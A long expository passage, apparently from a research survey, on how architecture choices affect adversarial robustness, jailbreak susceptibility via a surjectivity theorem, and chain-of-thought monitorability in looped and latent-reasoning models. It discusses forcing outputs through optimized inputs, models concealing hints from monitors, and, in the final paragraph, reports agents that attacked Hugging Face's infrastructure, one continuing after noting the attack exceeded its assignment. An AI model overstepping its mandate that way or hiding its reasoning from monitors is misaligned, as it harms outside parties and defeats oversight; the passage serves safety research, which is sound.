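All four networks use plain ReLU once trained, so the gains must come from better training. Training harder with ordinary ReLU gradients did not produce the same gains. Adding a second attack step during training raised robustness by only 0.6 points, and training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8 points.

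Replacing ReLU throughout the network helped more. SiLU raised robustness from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%. A ReLU network three times as deep reached 39.4% robustness.

SiLU also differs from ReLU in giving nonzero outputs for negative inputs. To isolate the effect of smoothness, Xie and colleagues designed a smooth function that outputs zero for negative inputs. Its robustness was 40.3%, which suggests that smoothness was responsible for most of the gain. They also tested ELU, whose slope is continuous only when its parameter is 1. Robustness was 41.1% at that setting and 33.2% when the parameter was 2. A variant that stays smooth at every setting lost only half a percentage point over the same range.

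Some earlier defences seemed to work only because they made gradients useless to the attacker, a problem known as gradient masking. They failed once attackers found a substitute for those gradients. Smooth activations give the attacker better gradients, so masking is unlikely to explain their robustness. The SiLU network's accuracy under attack also levelled off as the attack grew longer, falling from 43.7% after 10 steps to 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200.

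### Why the gain was smaller on CIFAR-10

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust models, mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. SiLU was again the best activation function, but it added only 0.8 points of robustness, or 1.13 points with extra unlabelled training images. Ten runs of the ReLU baseline varied by about a quarter of a point, so the gain is probably real. The ranking of the other smooth functions changed when the team added the extra images, and they concluded that "ReLU remains a good choice".

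Xie and colleagues had themselves found worse results on CIFAR-10 in a brief test with a smaller network. Some smooth functions raised robustness by 0.7 to 2.3 points, but SiLU and ELU made the network clearly less robust than ReLU did. SiLU also raised the error on the training images by 4.1 points.

Gowal and colleagues trained with a ten-step attack, so better gradients may have helped less. This can only be part of the explanation, because in the ImageNet experiment the smooth slope helped more in updating the weights than in building the attacks.

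Overfitting offers another explanation. In adversarial training, robustness on new images often peaks partway through and then falls, while robustness on the training images keeps rising. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, linked the size of this gap to the activation function's curvature, which they defined as the largest value of its second derivative. Their motivation was a bound on the smallest change to an image that can flip a classifier's decision. If the decision score is a margin $c$ away from flipping, has gradient $g$ and curves by at most $\nu > 0$ in any direction, then to a second-order approximation

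$$\|\delta^*\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right)$$

With $c$ and $\|g\|$ both equal to 1, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.83 if $\nu = 0.5$, but the bound falls to 0.5 if $\nu = 4$. In a two-layer network, the curvature of the score depends directly on the second derivative of the activation function. Singla and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to prove that lower curvature always makes a network more robust.

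The results on CIFAR-10 show why that caution is justified. LiSHT is the function $z\tanh(z)$. ReLU has no curvature value because of its kink.

| Activation | Curvature | Robustness, training images | Robustness, test images, end of training | Robustness, test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2.0 | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| ReLU | – | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
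| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

SiLU nearly closed the gap in performance between training and test images, but mainly by doing worse on the training images. With early stopping, which Gowal and colleagues used, ReLU was slightly ahead. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, SiLU did much better than ReLU at the end of training (24.3% against 18.8%), but the two were equal at their best checkpoints.

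A leaky ReLU also reduced the gap, from 33 points to 4, although it is not smooth. Its slope of 0.5 for negative inputs gives it a milder kink than ReLU. Reducing curvature too far can also lower robustness. In the family $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$, where $\beta = 1$ gives SiLU and larger values come closer to ReLU, robustness on test images at the end of training rose from 45.2% at $\beta = 0.5$ to 50.6% at $\beta = 10$.

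These results suggest that the effect differs between the datasets because a smooth slope helps a network that fits the attacked images poorly. On ImageNet, it reduced the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. On CIFAR-10, a ReLU network already fits the attacked images too closely. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

The effect of an activation function on robustness also depends on the training recipe. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 1,200 networks on three datasets. They found that smooth activation functions are sensitive to weight decay and did well only when it was not applied to the learned scales and shifts of the normalization layers. When each activation function was given its own best weight decay, ReLU matched or beat the smooth functions in most cases under a basic recipe of 100 epochs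 (passes through the data). With 400 epochs and averaging of the weights over training, SiLU did best on CIFAR-10, so testing only one of these recipes would have led to the wrong general conclusion about the activation function.

### Batch normalization

Image networks of that period mostly used batch normalization, which rescales each neuron using its values across a batch of images:

$$\hat{h}_i = \gamma\,\frac{h_i - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + c}} + \beta$$

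Here $h_i$ is the neuron's value for image $i$, $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are its mean and variance over the batch, $c$ is a small constant, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Batch normalization makes training faster and less sensitive to hyperparameters. LayerNorm computes the mean and variance over the coordinates of a single example instead.

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, reported that batch normalization reduces robustness on five standard datasets. They used ordinary training, without adversarial images. The table shows some of their results under PGD attacks. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and an ImageNet answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's top five.

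| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy without | Clean accuracy with | Robustness without | Robustness with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 90.4% | 91.5% | 32.8% | 22.0% |

In each row, batch normalization improved accuracy on ordinary images but worsened accuracy on adversarial ones, which developers usually don't measure. The team trained the SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks themselves, with several random seeds, but took the ImageNet networks pretrained from a software library, so that comparison is less tightly controlled. Batch normalization also made the CIFAR-10 networks worse at recognizing images with random noise, though results were mixed for other kinds of corruption, such as blur or snow.

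Galloway and colleagues suggest that batch normalization makes networks less resistant to adversarial inputs because it discards information. If a neuron's values are 1, 2 and 3 in one batch and 10, 20 and 30 in another, normalization turns both into about $-1.22$, 0 and 1.22. This removes differences in size that could help separate a clear example from an ambiguous one. Normalization also makes each image's representation depend on the other images in its batch, and stacking many such layers amplifies the effect.

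Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, instead blamed the switch that a network normally makes after training, from batch statistics to averages stored during training. Those averages describe clean images, but an attack shifts the values inside the network. When the team recomputed the mean and variance from the attacked test images, without retraining, the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%. On clean images it fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. In VGG16, accuracy under attack rose only from 53.7% to 57.6%, so stored averages probably explain more of the problem in some networks than in others. The team doesn't recommend the change as a defence, because it needs a large batch of images at test time.

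With adversarial training, Huang and colleagues found that batch normalization made networks more robust than LayerNorm and two other alternatives did. This doesn't contradict the 2019 result, since they compared batch normalization with other kinds of normalization in networks trained on attacked images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in their survey, *Adversarial Training*, that other researchers reduced the trade-off between accuracy and robustness by using separate batch normalization layers for clean and attacked images.

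Neither explanation of the harm applies fully to language models. LayerNorm and RMSNorm use no batch statistics and store no averages. They do discard the size of a sublayer's input, but the residual stream around the sublayer keeps it.

### Gates in image networks

Huang and colleagues also tested squeeze-and-excitation, a small learned gate that strengthens or weakens whole channels of an image network depending on the input. It improves accuracy on most vision tasks in ordinary training, but every standard version they tried made the network less robust in adversarial training. They suspect that the gate suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly. When they added a path that carried the original signal around the gate, the gate improved robustness instead, by about one point in their largest CIFAR-10 network.

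Gated attention works similarly, but the resemblance is too loose to predict its effect on jailbreaks. The result mainly shows that a component can improve ordinary performance while reducing robustness, and that a small change to how it is connected can reverse that harm.

### Robust image classification since then

Later models have surpassed the results from 2019 to 2022. The best result that Xie and colleagues reported on ImageNet was 58.6% robustness with 82.2% clean accuracy, from a larger network with SiLU. By October 2024, the survey by Zhao and colleagues listed a vision transformer that reached 71.0% robustness and 83.9% clean accuracy. That model had about a billion weights and had trained on a very large additional collection of images.

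Much of the difference comes from size and data. Zhao and colleagues list two networks with almost 200 million weights each: a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-L) with 58.5% robustness and a transformer (Swin-L) with 59.6%. Both designs normally use GELU and LayerNorm, so the debate over ReLU and batch normalization is about parts that leading image models have largely dropped.

Even the best model in the survey fell to 46.7% accuracy when the attacker was limited in the total change across all pixels rather than in the change to each pixel.

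### The surjectivity theorem

Attacks on language models differ from attacks on image models because the attacker chooses words, and there is no natural equivalent of changing every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. Developers can still use adversarial training by perturbing the vectors that represent tokens, and the survey describes several such methods. But SiLU's advantage on ImageNet is weak evidence about resistance to jailbreaks, even though SwiGLU contains the same function.

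Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked a more basic question about language models: can some input make a trained network produce any output one might name? A function with this property is surjective. Their central theorem says that for any continuous function $f$,

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

is surjective, where $\mathrm{LN}$ is LayerNorm. This is the familiar pre-norm design, with $f$ standing for attention or the feed-forward network.

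The proof uses the fact that normalization limits the size of $f$'s input. Since $f$ is continuous, its output is limited too, say to length $M$. In one dimension the rest is easy. Suppose $M = 3$, so the added term always lies between $-3$ and $3$, and we want an output of 10. At $x = 7$ the output is at most 10, and at $x = 13$ it is at least 10. Because the function has no jumps, it must equal 10 somewhere in that range.

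For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab rearrange the equation. To reach a target $y$, they need an $x$ with

$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

The right-hand side never has length greater than $\|y\| + M$, so it maps a ball of slightly larger radius into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous function from a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself, and that point is the required input.

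The same argument works for a whole sequence of tokens at once. It also works for a stack of layers, since each layer can produce any input the next one needs. The theorem holds for every setting of the weights, so it applies however the model is trained.

Changing the normalization doesn't help either. The proof requires only a continuous function with bounded output, so it also applies to RMSNorm and DynamicTanh and, by the same reasoning, to sandwich normalization and gated attention. A mixture of experts isn't continuous, because its output can jump when the router switches experts. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to most of Beam's layers, but that isn't evidence that Beam is safer.

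Jiang and Haghtalab also studied layers without the surrounding normalization and residual connection. For a simple form of linear attention, they proved surjectivity for almost all weights, leaving out exceptional settings that training would practically never hit. With a single token of one dimension, such a layer computes

$$b = kqv\,a^3$$

where $k$, $q$ and $v$ are its weights. As long as none of them is zero, every output $b$ has an input $a$, the cube root of $b/(kqv)$. Later tokens also receive a contribution from earlier ones, but the cubic term normally dominates for large inputs, so the outputs still cover the whole space.

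For some weights, softmax attention by itself is not surjective, meaning that no input can produce certain outputs. Making a token's vector longer reduces its attention to itself so quickly that the output stays within a limited region. A feed-forward network with ReLU or GELU can also fail to be surjective. With ReLU, for instance, an output coordinate can never fall below its bias if all the weights leading to it are positive. Adding pre-norm and a residual connection makes all these layers surjective.

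Removing normalization wouldn't necessarily make a model safe. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that the outputs a non-surjective model cannot produce might all be harmless. Conversely, a function that returns its input is surjective but can't do anything dangerous.

### From an input vector to a usable prompt

The theorem is not enough for an attacker who can only type prompts, because it allows the input to be any list of vectors, while a typed prompt can only use vectors that belong to tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, but these are still a finite set of points in a continuous space, and the required input will almost never be one of them.

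Text generation adds another restriction. The theorem assumes that the attacker controls the input at every position, but a chatbot's own words become its later inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that surjectivity then fails in a simplified model that feeds its output vector $b_1$ straight back in to produce $b_2$. All the layers together can move a vector by only a limited amount $C$, so

$$\|b_2 - b_1\| \le C$$

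and no prompt can produce two successive vectors that are further apart. Real models convert each output into a token before feeding it back, so this result doesn't describe them exactly either. It does show that surjectivity for whole sequences doesn't automatically extend to generated text.

The theorem also proves that an input exists without providing a way to find it. For GPT-2, finding one was easy. Jiang and Haghtalab chose 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, long after GPT-2 was trained, and 25 sequences of random words. They used gradient descent to find an input vector for each position in turn, which took about ten seconds per token. The method succeeded for all 45 texts, the longest of which had 50 words. However, it requires access to the weights and the ability to insert arbitrary vectors. Someone with that access could also remove the model's refusals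 by fine-tuning it.

The method is also limited because the attacker must already know the text they want. Someone who can write out instructions for a weapon learns nothing by making a model repeat them. Surjectivity is more relevant to attacks that force only the beginning of an answer, such as "Sure, the answer is", and let the model supply the rest. How much of the answer the attacker must fix in advance is still an open question.

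The gap is smaller for models with continuous inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab extended the theorem to a type of robot controller that turns observations into movements. An attacker may know exactly which path would make a drone crash, and a camera image can vary far more finely than a sentence. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the required input is a scene that could occur in front of the camera.

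Jiang and Haghtalab take the theorem as further evidence that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence and that developers should also filter model outputs. The advice is sensible, but the theorem adds only modest support for it. The theorem applies equally to a model that resists nearly every known jailbreak and to one that resists none, so developers cannot use it to choose between two pre-norm architectures.

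### Comparing language models

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) study small changes to a harmful prompt and attribute models' vulnerability to jailbreaks to specific network operations, including normalization and residual connections. They argue for a mechanism but don't show that changing one of these operations would make a model harder to jailbreak.

Controlled experiments link activation functions and normalization to adversarial resistance in image classifiers, but the link to jailbreak resistance in language models rests on theory. The matched models from the research on gating and outliers can't settle the question because their developers tested them only for capability, and comparisons of released models can't settle it either.

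A matched comparison on language models would probably have the same pitfalls as the image research. The result could depend on weight decay or the length of training, as it did for SiLU, so each architecture would need its own tuning. Some jailbreak methods also use the model's gradients to choose their words, and a new activation function could make those gradients less useful without making the model any safer, which is called gradient masking. Gowal and colleagues found an example in an image model that kept 71.1% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but only 60.6% under a stronger set of attacks. A fair test would therefore include attacks that don't use gradients, such as prompts written by people.

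## Reusing layers and how much reasoning a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Architecture affects how much reasoning they write down, because a standard transformer can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something.

The limit exists because information can move up through the layers and forward through the text, but never from a later layer back to an earlier one. Each layer works on the output of the layer below it, and attention adds information from earlier tokens only from the same level of the network. In a model with 60 layers, the output of layer 60 can reach layer 1 only if the model turns it into a token, which then enters at the bottom of the network in the next step.

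Suppose a task is to start with a number and apply a rule 200 times, each time to the previous result, and that each layer can apply the rule once. The 60-layer model can apply it 60 times before it has to write down the number it has reached and continue from there, so it writes at least three intermediate results before the answer. This holds only if the task has no shortcut. Adding 200 numbers does have one, because a model can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in eight rounds.

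*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, bases a safety argument on this limit. Long reasoning needs working memory, and a transformer working through a sufficiently long chain of steps must pass some of its intermediate results through the text it writes. If the most dangerous acts require long reasoning, a monitor should find some of that reasoning in the text.

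Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the argument. The text must contain information the model uses, but people may not be able to understand it. So far they mostly can, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. The incriminating part of the reasoning may also be short enough to stay inside the network while the written part looks harmless. Finally, the worst harms may not require difficult reasoning, though Korbak and colleagues think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

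They also distinguish the necessity of writing reasoning down from the propensity to do it. Models often write out steps they could have worked out silently, and monitors can catch misbehaviour in those steps too. But training can weaken the propensity without any change to the architecture, whereas the necessity remains as long as the task takes more sequential steps than the model's layers can carry out.

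### Running layers more than once

A looped transformer, or one with recurrent depth, runs some of its layers several times for each token. Developers use loops to get more computation from the same weights, which helps when memory is scarce. If $L_{\text{fixed}}$ layers run once and $L_{\text{loop}}$ layers run $R$ times, a token passes through

$$L_{\text{eff}} = L_{\text{fixed}} + R\,L_{\text{loop}}$$

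layers. If the 60-layer model runs its middle 40 layers three times, this gives $20 + 3 \times 40 = 140$ layers of computation per token. In the task above, the model now needs to write down only one intermediate result, after the 140th application.

Looping raises the limit, but a task with 10,000 steps would still force the model to write down some of its reasoning. An ordinary model with 140 layers would have the same limit as the looped one. Loops matter for monitoring mainly because they add depth without increasing the number of weights the model stores.

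Published looped models vary widely in depth. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model with 26.4 billion weights that fits on a laptop. It runs 12 of its 24 layers three times and the rest once, for 48 layer passes per token. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking normally runs all 48 of its layers four times, for 192.

In another design, continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of writing a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 5,120 numbers of 16 bits each can hold up to 81,920 bits. If nobody can read those vectors, 1,000 steps through 60 layers amount to 60,000 layers of hidden computation, far more than the 140 layers in the looped example.

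### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to compare such designs, because attention involves more steps than a simple linear map and it is unclear whether normalization should count as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) therefore proposes a measure based on circuits.

A circuit breaks a computation into gates. Each gate either combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work in parallel, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another. For a network with weights $\theta$ that computes the function $f_\theta$,

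$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \in C}\;\mathrm{length}(P)$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits that compute $f_\theta$, and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without that restriction, a gigantic lookup table of all inputs and outputs could count as a shallow version of the model.

One then marks the points in the computation that people can read, normally the input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any stretch between these points. Complexity theory gives some reason to think this depth matters, because under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that computers can solve in reasonable time, including a kind of planning.

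Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The model's code describes one such circuit. The method works backwards from one readable point until it reaches another. The depth at each operation is the operation's depth plus the largest depth among its inputs. An operation on more than two numbers becomes a tree of two-input operations, so a sum of $n$ numbers has depth $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$.

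Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (depth 1) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies (1), sums four products (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and sums four products (2), for a depth of 3.

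The bound for the whole network is 9. For Gemma 3 27B, the same method gives

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, that is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20, so nearly all the depth comes from the layers.

The team also worked out how the bound grows for other architectures. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width of the vectors and $N$ the number of latent reasoning steps.

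| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows at most like |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network that passes a state from token to token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Transformer with unreadable latent reasoning | $N L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Model with a lasting memory of unreadable activations | no bound in these quantities |

For a looped transformer, $L_{\text{eff}}$ replaces $L$, so the 60-layer example has roughly 2.3 times the depth of the same model without loops. The second row assumes that state updates must happen one after another. In Gated DeltaNet, the linear attention in many hybrid models, they don't have to. Each new state is a linear function of the old one, so a circuit can combine the updates in pairs, and the depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

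A low bound is more informative than a high one because it limits how much serial reasoning can stay hidden, whatever the model learns. A high bound shows only that there may be room for hidden reasoning. The model may not use that room, or a shallower circuit may compute the same function.

### Mixtures of experts and text diffusion

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less opaque serial depth than dense ones. Experts in the same layer run in parallel, so adding more of them adds weights but little depth. As evidence, the team used a program to compute a bound on this depth from each model's code. The bound was 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11.4 billion active weights and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B.

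Besides having different experts, the two models differ in depth and assumed text length. The first has 28 layers and its bound assumes 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and its bound assumes 131,072 tokens. The difference in text length changes the bound by only 128, according to the hand-derived formula for Gemma. The number of layers matters more, but even per layer, the bounds are about 146 for the first model and 235 for Gemma. Other design differences may explain part of this remaining gap.

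Later figures from the same program show the opposite. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture of experts, and 13,750 for the dense Gemma 4 31B. The program analyses a particular piece of code and doesn't look for the shallowest equivalent circuit, so the mixture's higher figure could reflect how the code handles routing. The case for mixtures of experts currently rests more on the argument about parallel experts than on these numbers.

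Engels and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, were mainly interested in a model that doesn't write one token after another. DiffusionGemma starts with a canvas of random tokens and revises all of them together, in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and a set of vectors, one for each position:

$$S = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell/\tau)\,W_E$$

Here $\ell$ holds the scores of all possible tokens at each position, $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how even the probabilities are, and $W_E$ is the table of token vectors. Each row of $S$ is therefore an average of token vectors, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. A person can read the tokens on the canvas but cannot read the averages without further work.

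The bound depends heavily on whether the averages count as readable. If they don't, all 48 steps form one unbroken computation with a bound of 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model DiffusionGemma is based on. If they do, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the base model's. The larger figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

To find out which figure is fairer, the team removed information from the averages. The model did as well as before on coding, maths and science benchmarks when each average distinguished only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability of at least 3%. Most of the tokens that passed a probability threshold matched or resembled the final text at the same position or a nearby one. The top-eight version kept many tokens that made no sense in context, because late in the process the model is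 often nearly certain of its first choice and the other seven are more or less arbitrary.

These results support the lower figure. DiffusionGemma also did about as well as Gemma 4 in tests of what a monitor could learn from the models' output. But reading the intermediate states doesn't explain how the model got from one to the next. Any token can change at any step, and later tokens can influence earlier ones, so the final text may not show the order of the model's reasoning. Engels and colleagues warn that their findings depend on details of this model, such as the formula that ties the vectors to token vectors, and that extensive reinforcement learning could make the intermediate states harder to read.

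### A version that works before training

Experiments like these need a finished model, so they come too late for a developer who is still choosing an architecture. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) define NLS depth in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, published by the research group Redwood Research. This version of opaque serial depth needs only the architecture, the training recipe and the planned use of the model. The researchers want developers to publish it.

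The calculation is nearly the same as Google DeepMind's, but Redwood has a more specific definition of a readable point. Such a point must meet three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Nearly all possible outputs are tokens whose meaning comes from that early training, or special markers with a clear meaning.
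- Nobody has modified the model to use those tokens for another kind of data, for example as a code for its internal activations.

Ordinary later training doesn't change a model's NLS depth, even if reinforcement learning makes its written reasoning unintelligible. Sheffield and colleagues accept this weakness because it lets developers determine the depth in advance, and they recommend also testing monitorability directly.

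The two approaches can give different answers for the same model. Redwood's rules exclude sums of several token vectors, because the model never received such inputs when it was trained on text. Applied literally, the rules would seem to classify DiffusionGemma's averages as opaque and make the 28.6-fold figure the relevant one. Engels and colleagues later found those averages largely readable, but a rule applied before training cannot take such findings into account.

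Across open models, NLS depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues expect slow growth to continue if developers keep scaling standard transformers. They worry more about designs such as full-bandwidth transformers, which pass an unreadable internal state from token to token. Hidden computation in such a model could continue through a whole context window, which is far more than running some layers three times would add.

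### Separating loops from general ability

Depth measures what an architecture allows, so researchers also have to test how models use that depth. This is difficult because better models need less written reasoning regardless of architecture. If a looped model reasons well without writing out its steps, the cause may be the extra depth or simply that it is a better model.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect measures of monitorability: no-CoT capability, which is what a model can work out without writing any reasoning, and controllability, which is its ability to reshape or obscure its written reasoning on purpose. No-CoT capability rose as perplexity after pretraining fell, and with some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The team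 considers both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that perplexity and no-CoT capability are strongly correlated, and argues that architecture can add to the effect. On this view, much of the loss of monitorability comes from ordinary progress in pretraining. A developer who avoided loops but kept lowering perplexity would still get a model that can do more in silence. To isolate the effect of looping, one would have to compare looped and ordinary models with the same perplexity.

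Another way to reduce the confusion is to vary the number of loops in a single model. Thinking Machines trained a research version of Inkling 2 Mini that can run with different numbers of loops. Its no-CoT time horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. This horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning, based on how long they take a person. On a test of serial reasoning, the model's scores kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it was trained with.

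The weights were the same throughout, so differences in size or training data can't explain the gain. More passes didn't help the model recall facts, which fits the idea that loops add reasoning steps rather than knowledge. But they also improved its results on long texts, so the gain wasn't confined to silent reasoning. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because a model trained to use several passes may do worse with one pass than a model of the same size trained without loops. The 16-second baseline could therefore be too low.

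The written reasoning grew shorter with more loops but stayed legible. Shorter reasoning may still be harder to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which introduced a widely used set of tests, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Legible reasoning can also omit an important step. In tests of whether the model would sabotage its task as an agent, sabotage showed no upward trend as loops were added.

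A looped model doesn't always write less than an ordinary one. In *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Inkling 2 Mini with Qwen3.8 27B, which has the same overall score on the company's index. Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 152,000 tokens per task, and Qwen3.8 27B wrote about 110,000. Qwen3.8 27B uses five times as many weights per token, so we can learn little about loops from this comparison, except that other differences can outweigh their effect on length.

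### Monitoring the same model at different depths

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested monitorability directly, partly because of speculation that loops might explain the lower monitorability OpenAI had reported for GPT-6 Astra. They ran two Ouro models with four, six and eight loops on eight kinds of task. In five of these, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess, and a monitor (another language model) judged whether the written reasoning revealed that the model had relied on this hint.

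A model may sometimes find the answer without the hint, so the score takes this into account. If $p_1$ is the share of correct answers with the hint and $p_0$ the share without it, at least a fraction

$$R_{\text{effect}} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct answers must be due to the hint. The monitorability score is the share of correct answers that the monitor flags, divided by $R_{\text{effect}}$ and capped at 1. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without. Then $R_{\text{effect}}$ is 0.75, and a monitor that flags 30% of the correct answers gets a score of 0.4.

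The declines were clearest when the prompt also told the model to conceal the hint. The table shows these declines for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, along with its share of correct answers and the average number of tokens it wrote under the same instruction.

| Task | Loops | Monitorability | Correct answers | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 4 | 77.9% | 54.0% | 10,276 |
| Logic | 8 | 41.8% | 49.0% | 10,592 |
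| Science | 4 | 40.8% | 52.4% | 7,082 |
| Science | 8 | 23.6% | 59.3% | 7,432 |
| Engineering | 4 | 54.4% | 64.2% | 7,693 |
| Engineering | 8 | 43.6% | 56.7% | 8,033 |

The model wrote slightly more with eight loops, so shorter reasoning can't explain the declines. General ability doesn't explain them well either. Accuracy rose on science questions and fell on the other two, and average accuracy over all eight tasks barely changed (66.7% with four loops, 67.2% with eight). Across both models and both kinds of concealment instruction, changes in accuracy did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability. This is the best available evidence that looping can reduce monitorability without making a model better overall.

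This evidence is still narrow. Monitorability stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. The logic set had only 50 questions, and the team kept only those on which the hint helped at every loop setting. These models normally run with four loops, so the results may not apply to a model designed to run with eight. The declines appeared when the model was instructed to hide something. More loops may have made it better at following those instructions, which would be a gain in controllability and not a sign that it wrote down less of its reasoning by default.

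Wang and colleagues also compared a finished looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When the models had no instruction to conceal, the looped model's average monitorability was 81.4%, against 67.2% to 76.9% for the others. With the instruction, it scored 78.8%, against 66.2% to 79.3% for the others. The models differ in training data and much else, so the comparison can't show that looping is harmless, but a looped model can evidently be as easy to monitor as an ordinary one. The paper also cites a September 2026 experiment in which Kuhn, Westover and a co-author found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

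Training can make a model easier or harder to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model's written reasoning to retain as much information as possible about its eventual output. The method restored much of the monitorability that some models had lost, for instance because training had compressed their reasoning, and it improved undamaged models on three safety benchmarks. If it also works on looped models, it could make them more likely to write their reasoning down. They still wouldn't need to, because they would still have the extra layers of computation.

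## Whether safety teams should have a say in architecture decisions

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance also makes it reveal less of its reasoning. The article made Astra's architecture a public controversy. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that an anonymous source had identified the technique as recurrent depth. 凤凰网's *突发：OpenAI Astra模型被曝安全风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's article, adds that the technique had also worried people inside OpenAI, and that the company had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible.

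Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, thought OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, who called the choice "potentially reckless". Wildeford had in mind an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. The models' written reasoning was one of the few things that let investigators work out what had happened. In one passage, an agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond its assignment, then decided to carry on because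 the other agents were doing it.

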